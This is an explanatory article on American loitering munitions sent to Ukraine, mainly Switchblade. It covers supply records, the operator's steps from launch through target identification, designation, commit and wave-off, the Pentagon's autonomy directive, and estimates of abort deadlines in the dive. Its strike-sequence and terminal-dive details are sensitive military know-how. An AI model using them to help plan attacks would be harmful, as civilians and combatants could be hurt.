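# Operator control of Switchblade and other American loitering munitions in Ukraine

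## American loitering munitions sent to Ukraine

A loitering munition is a single-use flying weapon that can wait over an area and search for a target before attacking, either by crashing into the target or by exploding just above it. Newspapers often call it a kamikaze drone. The United States has supplied Ukraine with several types since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. The best known is Switchblade, which a soldier launches from a tube. Its operator watches live video from the munition's camera, picks the target on a screen, and can call off the attack in its last seconds. In principle, this keeps a person in charge of every strike, which makes Switchblade a good test case for the debate over autonomous weapons.

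Loitering munitions differ from older weapons because they can wait in the air before striking. An artillery crew fires a shell at a set of coordinates and cannot stop it if a bus full of civilians pulls up there while the shell is in the air. With a fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin, an American anti-tank weapon, the gunner has to see a tank and lock the missile's seeker onto it before firing. The missile then guides itself, so the gunner can run for cover. A Switchblade crew can launch when it only suspects that a target is behind a ridge, and decide whether to strike while the munition is flying.

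A reusable drone can also wait and watch, often for much longer, but it returns afterwards, and if it is armed it drops or fires its weapons. A loitering munition has a built-in warhead and is destroyed when it strikes. After launch, the crew has a fixed number of minutes to find a target worth hitting, or it wastes the munition.

The categories overlap somewhat. The US Army classes Switchblade as a missile, while the Pentagon's aid lists put it among "unmanned aerial systems", the military's term for drones. The hobby quadcopters that Ukrainian units load with explosives are often single-use weapons too, and some units prefer them to Switchblade because they find the quadcopters easier to use.

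### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons classify them by a person's relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. When an operator is in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. For example, a Switchblade operator is in the loop when they spot a fuel truck on the screen, mark it and order the attack.

With a human on the loop, the machine chooses targets while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in its automatic mode, firing on incoming missiles that would arrive before a sailor could approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the choice. The Israeli Harpy, an older loitering munition, flies to an area, detects an enemy radar's signals and dives on the transmitter with no further human input.

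These labels describe a moment in an attack better than they describe a weapon. After a Switchblade operator gives the order to attack, onboard software tracks the target and steers toward it, and the operator can only break off the attack. For those few seconds, the operator's role looks more like that of the sailor beside the Phalanx than that of someone aiming a rifle.

### The four munitions

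Four names of loitering munitions appear repeatedly in American aid to Ukraine, and the weapons differ greatly in size and range. The figures for Altius are approximate and describe the unarmed aircraft from which its maker, Anduril, developed the armed version.

| Munition | Maker | Weight | Range | Endurance | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | AeroVironment | 2.5 kg | 10 km | 10 to 20 minutes, by version | People, light vehicles |
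| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | 15 to 34 kg (published figures differ) | About 40 km | 40 to 45 minutes | Tanks and other armor |
| Phoenix Ghost (Atlas) | Aevex | 9.5 kg | 120 km | 1 to 2 hours | Ground targets up to medium armor |
| Phoenix Ghost (Disruptor) | Aevex | 84 kg or more | About 600 km | 4.5 hours | Ground targets at long range |
| Phoenix Ghost (Dominator) | Aevex | 93 kg or more | Under 500 km | 4.6 hours | Ground targets at long range |
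| Altius-600M | Anduril | About 12 kg | Up to 440 km | About 4 hours | Ground targets |

The Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack. Its warhead, roughly equal to a 40-millimeter grenade, throws its fragments forward and is powerful enough for a machine-gun nest or a pickup truck but far too weak for a tank. The Switchblade 600 carries a warhead derived from the Javelin's.

Published weights for the Switchblade 600 vary from 15 to 34 kilograms, and some probably include the launch tube. Militarnyi's *Lithuania Receives First Batch of U.S.-Made Switchblade 600 Loitering Munitions* (2026), citing the US military, gives the highest figure, along with a length of about 1.5 meters and a range of 43.5 kilometers. Another published weight is 23 kilograms. *Switchblade*, a company history by Moncourtois and Hush (2020), puts the 600 at ten times the weight of the 300, or about 25 kilograms. It also traces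 the names to the diameters of the tubes, which are roughly three and six inches.

Details of Phoenix Ghost took longer to become public. When the Pentagon announced it in April 2022, a senior defense official described it as broadly similar to Switchblade. Outsiders learned little more until October 2024, when Aevex disclosed that the name covered a family of aircraft. The smallest is the size of a large model plane. Disruptor is about three meters long, needs a catapult or a rocket to launch, and carries 23 kilograms of payload. The number of Phoenix Ghosts sent is therefore a poor guide to what Ukraine received. It is also a poor guide to how much an operator could see and do during the attack, since the family has both autonomous and manual guidance.

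### A camera before it was a weapon

Switchblade began as an observation drone. According to Moncourtois and Hush, the US Army asked AeroVironment in 2004 for a small drone that a 105-millimeter gun could fire, so that gunners could check whether their shells were landing on target without sending a soldier forward. The company built one with a camera and a data link, the radio connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. The project went no further, but the company took the idea of a rugged aircraft in a tube to the Air Force's special operations command.

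A research contract for an armed version followed in 2006. The first model flew in tests in January 2007, and the next had a better warhead. The Army tested the weapon in the field in 2010, secured funding to improve it in 2011 and issued it to troops in 2012. By 2020 AeroVironment had built about 5,000. Work on the much larger Switchblade 600 began in 2014, and a live-fire demonstration followed in June 2015.

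The Switchblade's airframe had live video before it had a warhead, so AeroVironment did not add the video to satisfy lawyers or critics of autonomous weapons. The war in Afghanistan provided a reason to value it.

American patrols in Afghanistan kept running into ambushes. Aircraft took time to arrive and were often committed to other units, so the attackers could escape first. A bomb dropped in a built-up area could also kill residents. Javelins were heavy and expensive, and a patrol carried few of them or none. The small reconnaissance drones that troops already had could find the enemy but not attack. Switchblade had a camera and a small blast, and its operator could call off an attack. Soldiers liked it partly because it reduced the danger to civilians. Seventy-five Switchblades went to Afghanistan in late 2012, and Army commanders there soon asked for many more.

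In *AeroVironment eyes new factory, drone launches for Switchblade* (Losey, 2025), Brian Young, who runs the Switchblade program at AeroVironment, says the 300's fragmentation charge suited Iraq and Afghanistan, but the targets worth hitting in Ukraine tend to have thick armor. The company has since developed an armor-piercing version of the 300. The change of enemy also matters for the data link, because the Russian army has far more capacity to jam radio signals than the insurgents Switchblade was first meant for.

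### The record of supply

American weapons have reached Ukraine mainly in two ways. In a drawdown, the president orders equipment sent from US stocks, which is quick. Under the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative (USAI), the Pentagon pays manufacturers to supply Ukraine directly, and delivery can take months or years.

The United States first pledged Switchblades on March 16, 2022, three weeks into the invasion. The White House promised "100 Tactical Unmanned Aerial Systems" in an $800 million package but did not name the weapon. Another 600 followed in April. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine*, issued that June, confirms the total, listing "over 700" Switchblades. It also lists 121 Phoenix Ghosts, which press reports usually rounded to 120.

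The fact sheet's number covers the Switchblades Washington had committed, not necessarily those that had arrived. The fact sheet does not specify the model, but all or nearly all must have been 300s, because the 600 was still a prototype that had not finished testing.

Ukraine reported its first Switchblade strike in early May 2022, with a Switchblade 300 on a bunker in Kharkiv region. Russian troops recovered the remains, and it is unclear whether the munition exploded as intended or whether they had shot it down.

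The Switchblade 600 took longer to arrive. In October 2022 AeroVironment said that a first batch of ten would probably be in Ukraine within weeks. They reportedly arrived by the end of the year, and the first accounts of their use in combat date from spring 2023. The figure of ten comes only from the company, as the fact sheets never give a separate count for the 600. They do confirm that the Pentagon later bought more. The War Zone's *Ukraine Gets Huge Boost In Deadly Drone Capabilities From U.S* reproduces the official list for a USAI package of February 2023, worth about $2 billion in all, which includes both the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600. A running tally by Responsible Statecraft (2022) lists Switchblade and Phoenix Ghost in another USAI package, worth $1.3 billion, on July 19, 2023.

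By then Phoenix Ghost had overtaken Switchblade. Washington announced 580 more in July 2022 and over 1,100 that November. At the peak Aevex was shipping 230 munitions a month, and by December 2024 it had delivered 5,000 drones to Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Ukraine Security Assistance* (2024) lists contracts through December 19 of that year totaling $581 million for Phoenix Ghost and $102 million for the two Switchblades together. The comparison is slightly biased against Switchblade because it covers only USAI purchases and leaves out any weapons that came from American stocks. A separate line shows $93 million going to AeroVironment for drones to refill those stocks. Even if all of that money bought Switchblades, the Phoenix Ghost total would still be roughly three times as large.

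Altius is the least clearly documented of the four. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Ukraine Fact Sheet 7 June*, from 2024, lists it without a quantity. By then, Switchblade and Phoenix Ghost were also listed without quantities. The sheet uses the name "Altius-600", without the M that marks the armed version, so the official record alone does not establish whether Ukraine received a weapon or a reconnaissance aircraft. Anduril's statements are stronger evidence that Ukraine received a weapon, because the company says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

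### Supply and use since 2025

The State Department and the Pentagon have not updated their fact sheets since early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). Congress has provided no significant new money since April 2024 beyond about $400 million a year, and the Pentagon briefly paused aid twice in 2025. Ukraine says it makes more than half of its own weapons. Its industry has become best at making drones, so Kyiv no longer has to rely on Washington for loitering munitions.

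Deliveries may have continued, however. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of August 2026, the goods and services delivered under USAI came to 57.3 percent of the money appropriated for it since 2022. Much equipment may therefore still be due under old contracts, and some of it could be loitering munitions. NATO allies also now pay for American arms for Ukraine through a purchasing scheme set up in 2025.

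Ukraine accounted for 18 percent of AeroVironment's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, and the company expected that share to fall below 5 percent the following year, according to iTiger's *AeroVironment (AVAV) Q4 2025 Earnings Transcript*. These figures cover all of AeroVironment's products, including its unarmed Puma reconnaissance drones, so they do not show how much revenue came from Switchblade. However, such a steep fall would be unlikely if Switchblade shipments to Ukraine were growing.

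AEVEX (2026) reported $72.2 million in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 from a "Deep Strike" program in US European Command's area of responsibility, which includes Ukraine. The program may involve the long-range Phoenix Ghost types, but this is only a reasonable guess because the results name neither the customer nor the aircraft.

New orders for the 600 provide even less information about Ukraine. *Switchblade 600* (Σταύρου, 2026) describes a $51 million US Army purchase that August, which included some munitions for an unnamed ally. The ally could be any of several countries buying the 600. Lithuania, for example, signed its contract in December 2022 and received its first batch only in October 2026.

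The clearest evidence of use concerns the Switchblade 600. On June 11, 2024, a Switchblade hit a Russian Buk air-defense launcher in Donetsk region after flying more than 30 kilometers, well beyond the 300's range. In October 2025, Losey wrote that Ukraine's military "has made extensive use of Switchblades", though the article was a trade-show report that relied heavily on an AeroVironment executive. Use of the 300 seems to have declined as Russian air defenses and jamming improved.

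Altius fared worse. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using the drones in 2024 after they kept losing communication and missing their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Reuters reported in November 2025 that two Altius drones had failed in US Air Force tests that month, and judged that Western drone makers in general had had limited impact on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent reached a similar conclusion, but warned that corporate publicity and military secrecy make the real impact hard to judge.

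## The operator's tasks from launch to impact

Software steers the Switchblade during the final attack, so an operator who is "in the loop until impact" does not fly it by hand all the way to the target. The operator can stop the attack only until slightly before impact.

Choosing a target, steering toward it and supervising the attack are separate jobs, and a weapon can automate two of them while leaving the third to a person. In a hypothetical example, a Ukrainian crew with a Switchblade 300 hears that a Russian fuel truck has parked behind a ridge four kilometers away.

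### Launch and the flight out

The crew first decides whether a reported target justifies using a munition. The report may come from a soldier on the radio or from another drone. If the crew decides to strike, the operator enters a location or a route, and a practiced crew can launch in under two minutes. AeroVironment designed the digital data link in its 2016 version of the Switchblade 300 so that one of the company's reconnaissance drones could send the munition a mission plan automatically.

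After the munition leaves the tube, its wings spring open and its autopilot keeps it in the air. Launching uses up the munition, but the crew still has full choice over what to hit. The operator can redirect it, or detonate the warhead in midair if no target turns up.

The Switchblade 300 cruises at roughly 100 kilometers an hour, so it takes about two and a half minutes to reach the truck. The munition can follow the programmed route by itself, or the operator can steer it. Manual steering is more like giving directions than flying an aircraft, because the autopilot keeps the 2.5-kilogram munition steady in the wind.

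### Search and identification

Once the munition passes the ridge, the operator searches for a target by video. The Switchblade 300 carries a color camera for daylight and an infrared camera that detects heat. It flies below about 150 meters, so the operator sees a small patch of ground in fair detail but little around it. Software keeps the munition in the air while the operator searches. The newest Switchblades have automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects in the video, but crews in 2022 presumably had to find targets themselves.

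When a possible target such as a truck comes into view, the operator needs positive identification (PID), which means reasonable certainty that it is a lawful target. This step of the attack depends the most on the operator and the least on the software. A truck carrying fuel to a Russian battalion can look much like one carrying fuel to a village. The munition can send back the truck's GPS coordinates, but a match with the original report only confirms that a truck is at the reported location. The operator has to judge whether the truck is a lawful target from its markings, the people around it and whatever else the crew knows about the area.

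Nothing irreversible has happened yet, so an operator with doubts can circle for another look, ask the crew of a reconnaissance drone what they can see, or leave the truck alone and search for another target. Battery life is the main limit on these options.

### Designation and commit

Once satisfied, the operator marks the truck in the video. This step, called designation, gives the target tracker an object to follow whether the truck stays parked or drives off.

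The tracker does not receive everything the operator knows when it takes over. The operator has identified a Russian military fuel truck, but the tracker follows a shape in a video image and can do so without any information about what the shape is or whom it belongs to. If the operator identified the truck incorrectly, even a perfect tracker will guide the warhead to the wrong target.

After designating a truck, the operator can still remove the mark, move it to a different vehicle, or keep watching while the tracker holds the truck in view. The attack starts only when the operator gives the order to begin the final run, called commit. After that order, inaction no longer spares the truck, and the munition destroys it unless the operator intervenes.

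On recent versions of the 300, the operator can also choose how the munition attacks. AeroVironment's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade® Loitering Munitions* (2025) describes a touchscreen on which the operator taps the target, picks from several angles of attack and selects the point at which the warhead explodes. Because the 300's warhead throws its fragments forward, an operator could, for example, choose an angle that points them away from a nearby house. The company also advertises "continuous" positive identification, which presumably means that the target stays in view during the approach, so the operator can keep checking that it was identified correctly.

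### The dive and the explosion

After the operator commits, the munition accelerates to as much as 160 kilometers an hour and enters terminal homing, in which the tracker steers it onto the truck. The operator now watches for a reason to stop the attack, such as someone walking out from behind the truck or a closer view showing that it is the wrong vehicle. The operator can then send a wave-off, look again and recommit to the same truck or another target.

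Miralles (2015), in the AeroVironment patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, explains why it is hard to call off an attack with most guided weapons. As a guided bomb falls, the area of ground it can still reach shrinks, leaving less room to change the target or miss on purpose. The patented aircraft has a motor and enough lift to climb out of its dive, so it can switch from homing back to searching when the operator sends a signal. A patent may cover designs that its owner never builds, so this one is weak evidence about any particular Switchblade, but it fits the company's advertising, which calls the wave-off "patented".

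*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes earlier Switchblade 600s as largely piloted by operators who gave up control only at the final dive. AeroVironment says operators can abort an attack and try again. The two accounts agree if the article uses "control" to mean steering, so that the operator stops piloting at the dive but can still abort, at least while the data link works. The article adds that those 600s could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link, in which case the operator could neither steer nor abort.

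By comparison, the pilot of an ordinary explosive quadcopter often flies it into the target by hand, wearing video goggles and correcting the course until the picture cuts out, which takes considerable skill. Switchblade's tracker does the most difficult part of the flying, but the operator no longer controls by hand exactly where the munition goes.

A fuse sets off the warhead, so nobody has to press a button at the right instant. On the 300, the operator can set the height of the explosion in advance and adjust it during the flight. The blast destroys the camera, so the last picture the crew receives shows the target just before the strike. The crew needs another drone or an observer to find out whether the attack worked or whom it hurt.

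### The 300's controls and the 600's

The sequence is broadly the same for both munitions, but the equipment differs. AeroVironment built the original 300 to work with the ground control station that soldiers already used for its small reconnaissance drones, including the Raven and the Puma. One crew could find a target with a reusable drone and then attack it with a Switchblade from the same controller. The touchscreen, the panning camera and the choice of attack angles are features of a later version called Block 20. The 300s that the United States pledged in the spring of 2022 were probably older, so the first Ukrainian crews may not have been able to do everything described in the 2025 brochure.

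The 600 came with a touchscreen tablet and a long-range antenna from the start, and takes about ten minutes to set up. Its operator can steer manually or let the software fly. Flying the munition to its full range of 40 kilometers takes about 20 minutes, which leaves about 20 more to search. The operator is usually much farther from the target than a 300 crew is, and more dependent on what the camera shows. But the 600's intended targets are easier to recognize, because tanks, unlike pickup trucks, are hard to mistake for civilian vehicles.

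In the versions AeroVironment announced in October 2025, the two share a tablet interface and the wave-off and recommit functions, partly to reduce training time.

### Compared with TOW and Javelin

Two American anti-tank missiles that Ukraine also uses, TOW and Javelin, are at opposite ends of the range of operator control after launch. TOW, which dates from around 1970, trails thin wires as it flies. The gunner keeps the sight's crosshairs on the tank until the missile hits, and the launcher sends steering corrections down the wires. Newer versions use radio instead. A Javelin gunner has no control over the missile after firing.

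| Weapon | Who chooses the target, and when | Who steers | What a person can do after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-guided TOW | Gunner, before launch | Gunner, by holding the sight on the target until impact | Move the aim to another target or steer into the ground |
| Javelin | Gunner, before launch | Missile | Nothing |
| Switchblade | Operator, usually after launch | Autopilot or operator on the way, target tracker in the dive | Choose or change the target, then call off the attack until the last few seconds |

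Switchblade's clearest advantage is that its operator can choose the target minutes after launch, with a close view of it, whereas the gunners of both missiles must have a target before they fire. Switchblade also allows more supervision than Javelin, but the difference is easy to exaggerate, because a Javelin reaches its target within seconds, which leaves little time for a vehicle such as a bus to arrive there. A munition that stays in the air for 20 or 40 minutes needs a way to change its target far more than a missile does.

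TOW requires the most steering from a person. The gunner has to stay in place with a clear view of the tank for up to about 20 seconds, while the tank's crew may be shooting back. Steering by hand is also not valuable in itself. An automatic tracker does not react to enemy fire, but a gunner may duck, and the missile may then veer off and hit someone else.

Hand steering does, however, give a TOW gunner a reason to keep paying attention, because a gunner who stops will probably miss. A Switchblade will probably hit even if its operator looks away after commit, since the tracker needs no further help. The operator has to concentrate after that point only in case the attack should be called off. People are generally worse at watching a machine that usually works than at a task that keeps their hands busy.

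### The Pentagon's definition

The main US policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 had ordered an update, and warned against any revision that would shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline, so the January 2023 wording may be out of date.

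In that wording, a semi-autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by an operator. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

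The operator has to be a human being, because the Pentagon's revised text on autonomous weapons defines an operator as "a person". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed out that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" from the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the definition of an operator makes that change less alarming than it looks.

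Switchblade clearly fits the semi-autonomous category when a crew uses it as described above. Launch activates the weapon, but it attacks only after an operator has marked an object and committed to the attack. The tracker's steering does not affect the classification, because the Pentagon expressly allows terminal homing on a selected target. Selecting the target after launch does not affect it either.

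A weapon classified as autonomous generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this review if it has no mode meant for autonomous operation. It must still pass realistic tests, and its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's.

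The category is a poor measure of control after launch, though. The Pentagon expressly includes "fire and forget" homing munitions, so Javelin is also semi-autonomous, even though nobody can stop it after launch. The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, so it does not cover the wire-guided TOW. Switchblade's label depends only on a person having selected the target, and is unaffected by the live video link, the wave-off or the second chance to identify the target.

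Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the earlier version from the think tank CSIS, noted that the policy contained no such requirement and never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 revision requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the appropriate level or require a human in the loop. The official's statement may well be true of how American forces use their weapons, even though the directive does not guarantee it.

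In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require military systems with autonomous functions to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If such a rule applied to ordinary guided missiles, Switchblade would satisfy it much more easily than Javelin.

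The directive governs the US military and does not bind Ukrainian crews, who answer to their own commanders and to the laws of war. For a Switchblade in Ukraine, the definition is useful mainly for describing how the weapon works. Two awkward situations show the definition's limits.

### When the tracker slips

Suppose the fuel truck is parked beside a farmer's van. The operator marks the truck and commits to the attack. Smoke drifts across the picture, and when it clears, the tracker is following the van. If the munition hits the van, it will have attacked something no operator selected, which sounds like the definition of an autonomous weapon.

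The word "intended" rules that out, because the category depends on how the weapon is supposed to work, and a tracker that jumps to the wrong vehicle is malfunctioning. The directive calls this a "failure" leading to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. That classification seems right, since a rifle does not become a different kind of weapon when it misfires. But the label "semi-autonomous" therefore does not guarantee that a person chose what the weapon hits. Only testing can establish how often the tracker stays on the right object, especially in smoke or among similar vehicles.

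The weapon would have an autonomous mode if engineers had designed the tracker to pick the next best vehicle whenever it lost the first, because choosing targets would then be an intended function of the software. On the operator's screen, this could look exactly the same as a tracker switching vehicles by accident.

The Pentagon allows operators to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If an operator has selected a whole column, a tracker that slips from one tank to the next stays within the selection. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a group. Just Security describes a borderline case, in which a swarm of drones sets out to attack a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether a tank hiding alone in the woods still belongs to the group that a commander approved 20 minutes earlier.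 A Switchblade operator who marks a single vehicle shortly before the attack mostly avoids this problem.

An operator who notices the slip and lets the attack continue when they could wave off has, in effect, selected the van, and should need the same positive identification for it as for the truck. This is an inference from the definition, since the Pentagon has not addressed the situation directly. It also assumes the operator has time to wave off. The operator of a 300 can cancel the dive only until about four seconds before impact, which is roughly 180 meters from the target at 160 kilometers an hour. If the tracker slips after that, the operator cannot stop the attack.

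Software might help here. In one version of the design that Miralles patented, the aircraft returns to search by itself when its software detects a sudden change in the scene. This autonomy is fairly reassuring because the software can use it only to stop an attack. But it would work only if the software detected the change that had fooled the tracker, and it would be of little use to the crew if harmless changes, such as a puff of smoke, also stopped attacks.

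### When one operator hands over to another

The 600 can fly farther than a single ground antenna can conveniently control it. To use its full range, a crew sets up two long-range antennas, and one operator hands off the munition to another in flight. AeroVironment lists a "handoff and relay" range of more than 100 kilometers for the newer Block 2 version. A relay carries an operator's signals farther without changing who controls the munition.

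A soldier well behind the front might launch a Switchblade 600 and hand control to a second soldier near the target. If the handoff happens on the way, it raises few difficulties, because the second operator searches for the target, identifies and designates it, and commits to the strike, while the first does little more than deliver the munition. The arrangement may even improve the decision, because someone closer to the fighting is more likely to know which vehicles are friendly and where civilians are still living.

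A handoff after designation is more troubling, because the second operator may know less about the target. The first operator might watch a vehicle for several minutes, see soldiers unload ammunition from it and mark it, while the second receives only a picture of the marked vehicle. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition even if the second operator did not know why the first had chosen the vehicle, because the definition requires "an operator" to select the target but does not require the same operator to order the attack.

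Artillery crews routinely rely on a distant observer to identify targets they can't see themselves, but the observer normally keeps watching and can report that the situation has changed. After a handoff, the first operator may have no picture, and the second may not know what would count as a change. For example, only someone who saw both groups could tell that the people now near the vehicle are different from the ones the first operator saw. It would be safer for the second operator to treat the mark as a suggestion and identify the target afresh before committing, though this would use some of the 600's remaining flight time.

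In American forces, both operators and their commander remain responsible after the handover, because the directive requires appropriate care from anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon. To work out afterwards who made a mistake, an investigator would need to know who placed the mark, who gave the order and what each of them could see at the time. The Senate committee's draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would require military systems to keep records of target selection data, which could show at least who placed the mark.

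## Calling off an attack

A wave-off is an operator's command that breaks off a Switchblade's attack after the operator commits to it and before impact. An operator who has doubts before committing doesn't need a wave-off and can keep searching. The term comes from aircraft carriers, where an officer on deck can wave off a pilot who is about to land badly, and the pilot climbs away and tries again.

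In April 2019 the U.S. Army's *Request for Information (RFI) for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS)* described a class of weapon that would need "no further operator input" once the operator had selected a target in the final phase of flight. The Army also wanted the operator to be able to abort, abort and redirect the munition, disarm it, and detonate it on command. The Army later bought the Switchblade 300 for this role.

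### After the wave-off

American troops in Afghanistan waved off a Switchblade 300 attack by pulling back on a joystick, which made the munition pull out of its dive, according to an August 2015 article by the military technology outlet C4ISRNET. The Army's technical requirements of January 2022, which the website GlobalSecurity reproduces, call for the weapon to disarm automatically after a wave-off, presumably so that it doesn't explode if it then clips a tree.

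When the operator calls off an attack, the munition normally goes back to searching. In the design that Miralles patented for AeroVironment, the aircraft stores the point where its dive began and flies back there, or to another spot from which its camera can pick up the target sooner. It arrives pointing the right way for another attack and can alert the operator. The motor may be off during the dive, but the aircraft needs it, and battery power, to climb back to its old height because drag has used up some of its energy. Miralles expected an aircraft of one to two kilograms to stay up for about 10 to 30 minutes even with repeated dives and climbs.

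After a wave-off, the operator can recommit to the same target or another one, though a nearly empty battery may rule out a second attempt. If the operator called off the attack because a farmer was walking past the fuel truck, and the farmer has since gone, the second attack may come only a minute after the first. But a recommit is a new attack order, and the scene can change in a minute, so the operator ought to identify the target again. AeroVironment (2020) describes an arming sequence that a person must carry out. The company does not say whether the operator repeats it after each wave-off, but that would make sense because the warhead has disarmed itself.

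If no acceptable target remains, the operator can destroy the munition in the air by setting off the warhead. The Switchblade 300's pellets fly forward, so an operator who detonates it during the dive because someone has appeared beside the target may send the pellets toward that person. Pulling up first and detonating over an empty field would be safer.

Sources disagree on whether a crew can recover a Switchblade after calling off an attack. Gizmodo's *America’s Kamikaze Drone Makes the Skies Way Less Friendly*, from 2013, describes the operator cancelling a strike and bringing the aircraft back for later use, and Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* also describes recovery. C4ISRNET, which interviewed the head of the Army's program, states that a Switchblade is not recoverable once launched. The Army's 2022 requirements support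 C4ISRNET's account, because they list a recoverable munition as a goal rather than a minimum requirement. A crew that calls off an attack and finds no other target therefore still loses the munition, which gives a crew with few of them some reason to go through with the strike.

Miralles also describes using the wave-off to inspect a possible target. A small fixed camera may not show enough detail from a distance to tell one vehicle from another, so the operator can start a dive to get a closer look, intending to break it off, and may do this several times in one flight. This reverses the safe order of steps, because the operator dives at an object before identifying it and relies on the wave-off to avoid hitting it. A moment's distraction or a lost link during the dive could lead to an unintended strike. Under the Army's 2019 request, by contrast, other observers or sensors would identify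 the target before launch.

### Why there is a deadline

Miralles draws the shrinking area a guided bomb can reach as a cone, with the bomb at its tip and every path inside it ending on the ground. A Switchblade can climb, so for most of its dive it can still pull up. In the last few seconds it can no longer turn sharply enough to miss the ground and, like the bomb, can only change where it hits.

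Miralles puts this moment at about two to three seconds before impact. One of the patent's claims, which define its owner's exclusive rights, covers an aircraft that resumes searching if the abort signal arrives at least two seconds before the aircraft's closest approach to the target.

A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. At the last possible moment for an abort, Miralles gives the aircraft enough lift to pull 2 to 2.5 times the force of gravity. At 2 times, about half of the lift supports the aircraft's weight and the other half bends its path upward. At 160 kilometers an hour, that path has a radius of about 200 meters. Pulling out of a 45-degree dive along this curve uses roughly 60 meters of height, and an aircraft in such a dive is 60 meters above the ground a little under two seconds before impact.

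The 45-degree angle is an assumption, and the calculation ignores the time the aircraft takes to respond, but it shows that the deadline depends on the dive. A shallow approach leaves more time to call off the attack than a steep one, and a faster munition needs more room. The choice of attack angles on the newer 300 probably changes the deadline as well, although AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet v04* (2025) lists the wave-off feature without giving a time for it.

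An operator who misses the deadline might still be able to move the point of impact. A sideways acceleration of twice gravity shifts the path by about 10 meters in one second, again ignoring the response time, which could be enough to hit the road instead of a person. This is plausible because Miralles's design can accept a new target mark by radio. However, C4ISRNET's account of the 300 doesn't mention such a last-second option, and an operator would have to react very quickly to use it.

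### Where the four seconds come from

The patent's figure of two seconds differs from the four seconds usually given for the Switchblade 300. The longer figure comes from William Nichols, who ran the Army's program for small loitering munitions and told C4ISRNET in 2015 that the operator could wave off the missile "within approximately four seconds of detonation". The article explains that the operator has to pull back on the joystick at least four seconds before the explosion, so the quote does not mean that an attack can be called off during the last four seconds.

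Nichols was well placed to know, having led the Army's testing of Switchblade, according to the Los Angeles Times' June 2012 article *Pentagon to soon deploy pint-sized but lethal Switchblade drones*. But he gave the figure in an interview as "approximately" four seconds, and the article describes no test to support it.

The same number appears in the Army's requirements seven years later. Hughes reports in *US Army issues new Sources Sought for an LMAMS loitering weapon system* that the Army sent out these requirements with a notice to industry on January 19. AeroVironment had already won a $79.9 million contract in April 2020 to meet the same need with the Switchblade 300. GlobalSecurity's copy of the requirements lists a wave-off "=4 seconds prior to impact". The equals sign must be a garbled "at least" or "at most", because it also appears before the 15 minutes the weapon must be able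 to fly, surely a minimum, and the two minutes allowed for getting it ready, surely a maximum. On either reading, the munition has to obey a wave-off with four seconds left.

The Army set four seconds as both its minimum and its goal, so it didn't ask manufacturers for anything better. The document is good evidence that this was the official standard for this class of weapon. It doesn't show how a Switchblade performs, and it is hardly an independent check on what Nichols said, since it came from the program he used to run. Other official descriptions give no number. According to the U.S. Army's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2022), the operator can wave off or redirect the munition "prior to impact, if necessary". AeroVironment's 2020 announcement says the operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact".

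The two-second and four-second figures can be reconciled because they start from different events. Nichols counts from when the operator's hand moves, while the time in the patent claim starts when the signal reaches the aircraft. Miralles allows another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for the operator and suggests that an input three seconds before closest approach may be enough. Adding time for the radio link and a margin for a steep dive or a gust of wind brings the total close to four seconds. It is unknown whether AeroVironment's engineers arrived at the number this way.

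Four seconds is the better figure for a crew in the field because it describes the weapon the Army issued, whereas the patent covers a range of possible aircraft.

### How far away the operator must see the problem

A Switchblade 300 flying at 160 kilometers an hour is 178 meters from its target with four seconds left and 89 meters away with two seconds left. The operator has to act by then, but the video takes time to arrive, the operator takes time to understand it and move a hand, and the command takes time to travel back. If these delays total 1.5 seconds, the munition covers another 67 meters. For the operator to meet the four-second deadline, the reason to abort must be in view when the munition is still about 244 meters out.

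| Deadline for the abort | Distance at the deadline | Distance at which the reason must be visible, with 0.5 seconds of delay | The same, with 1.5 seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds before impact | 178 m | 200 m | 244 m |
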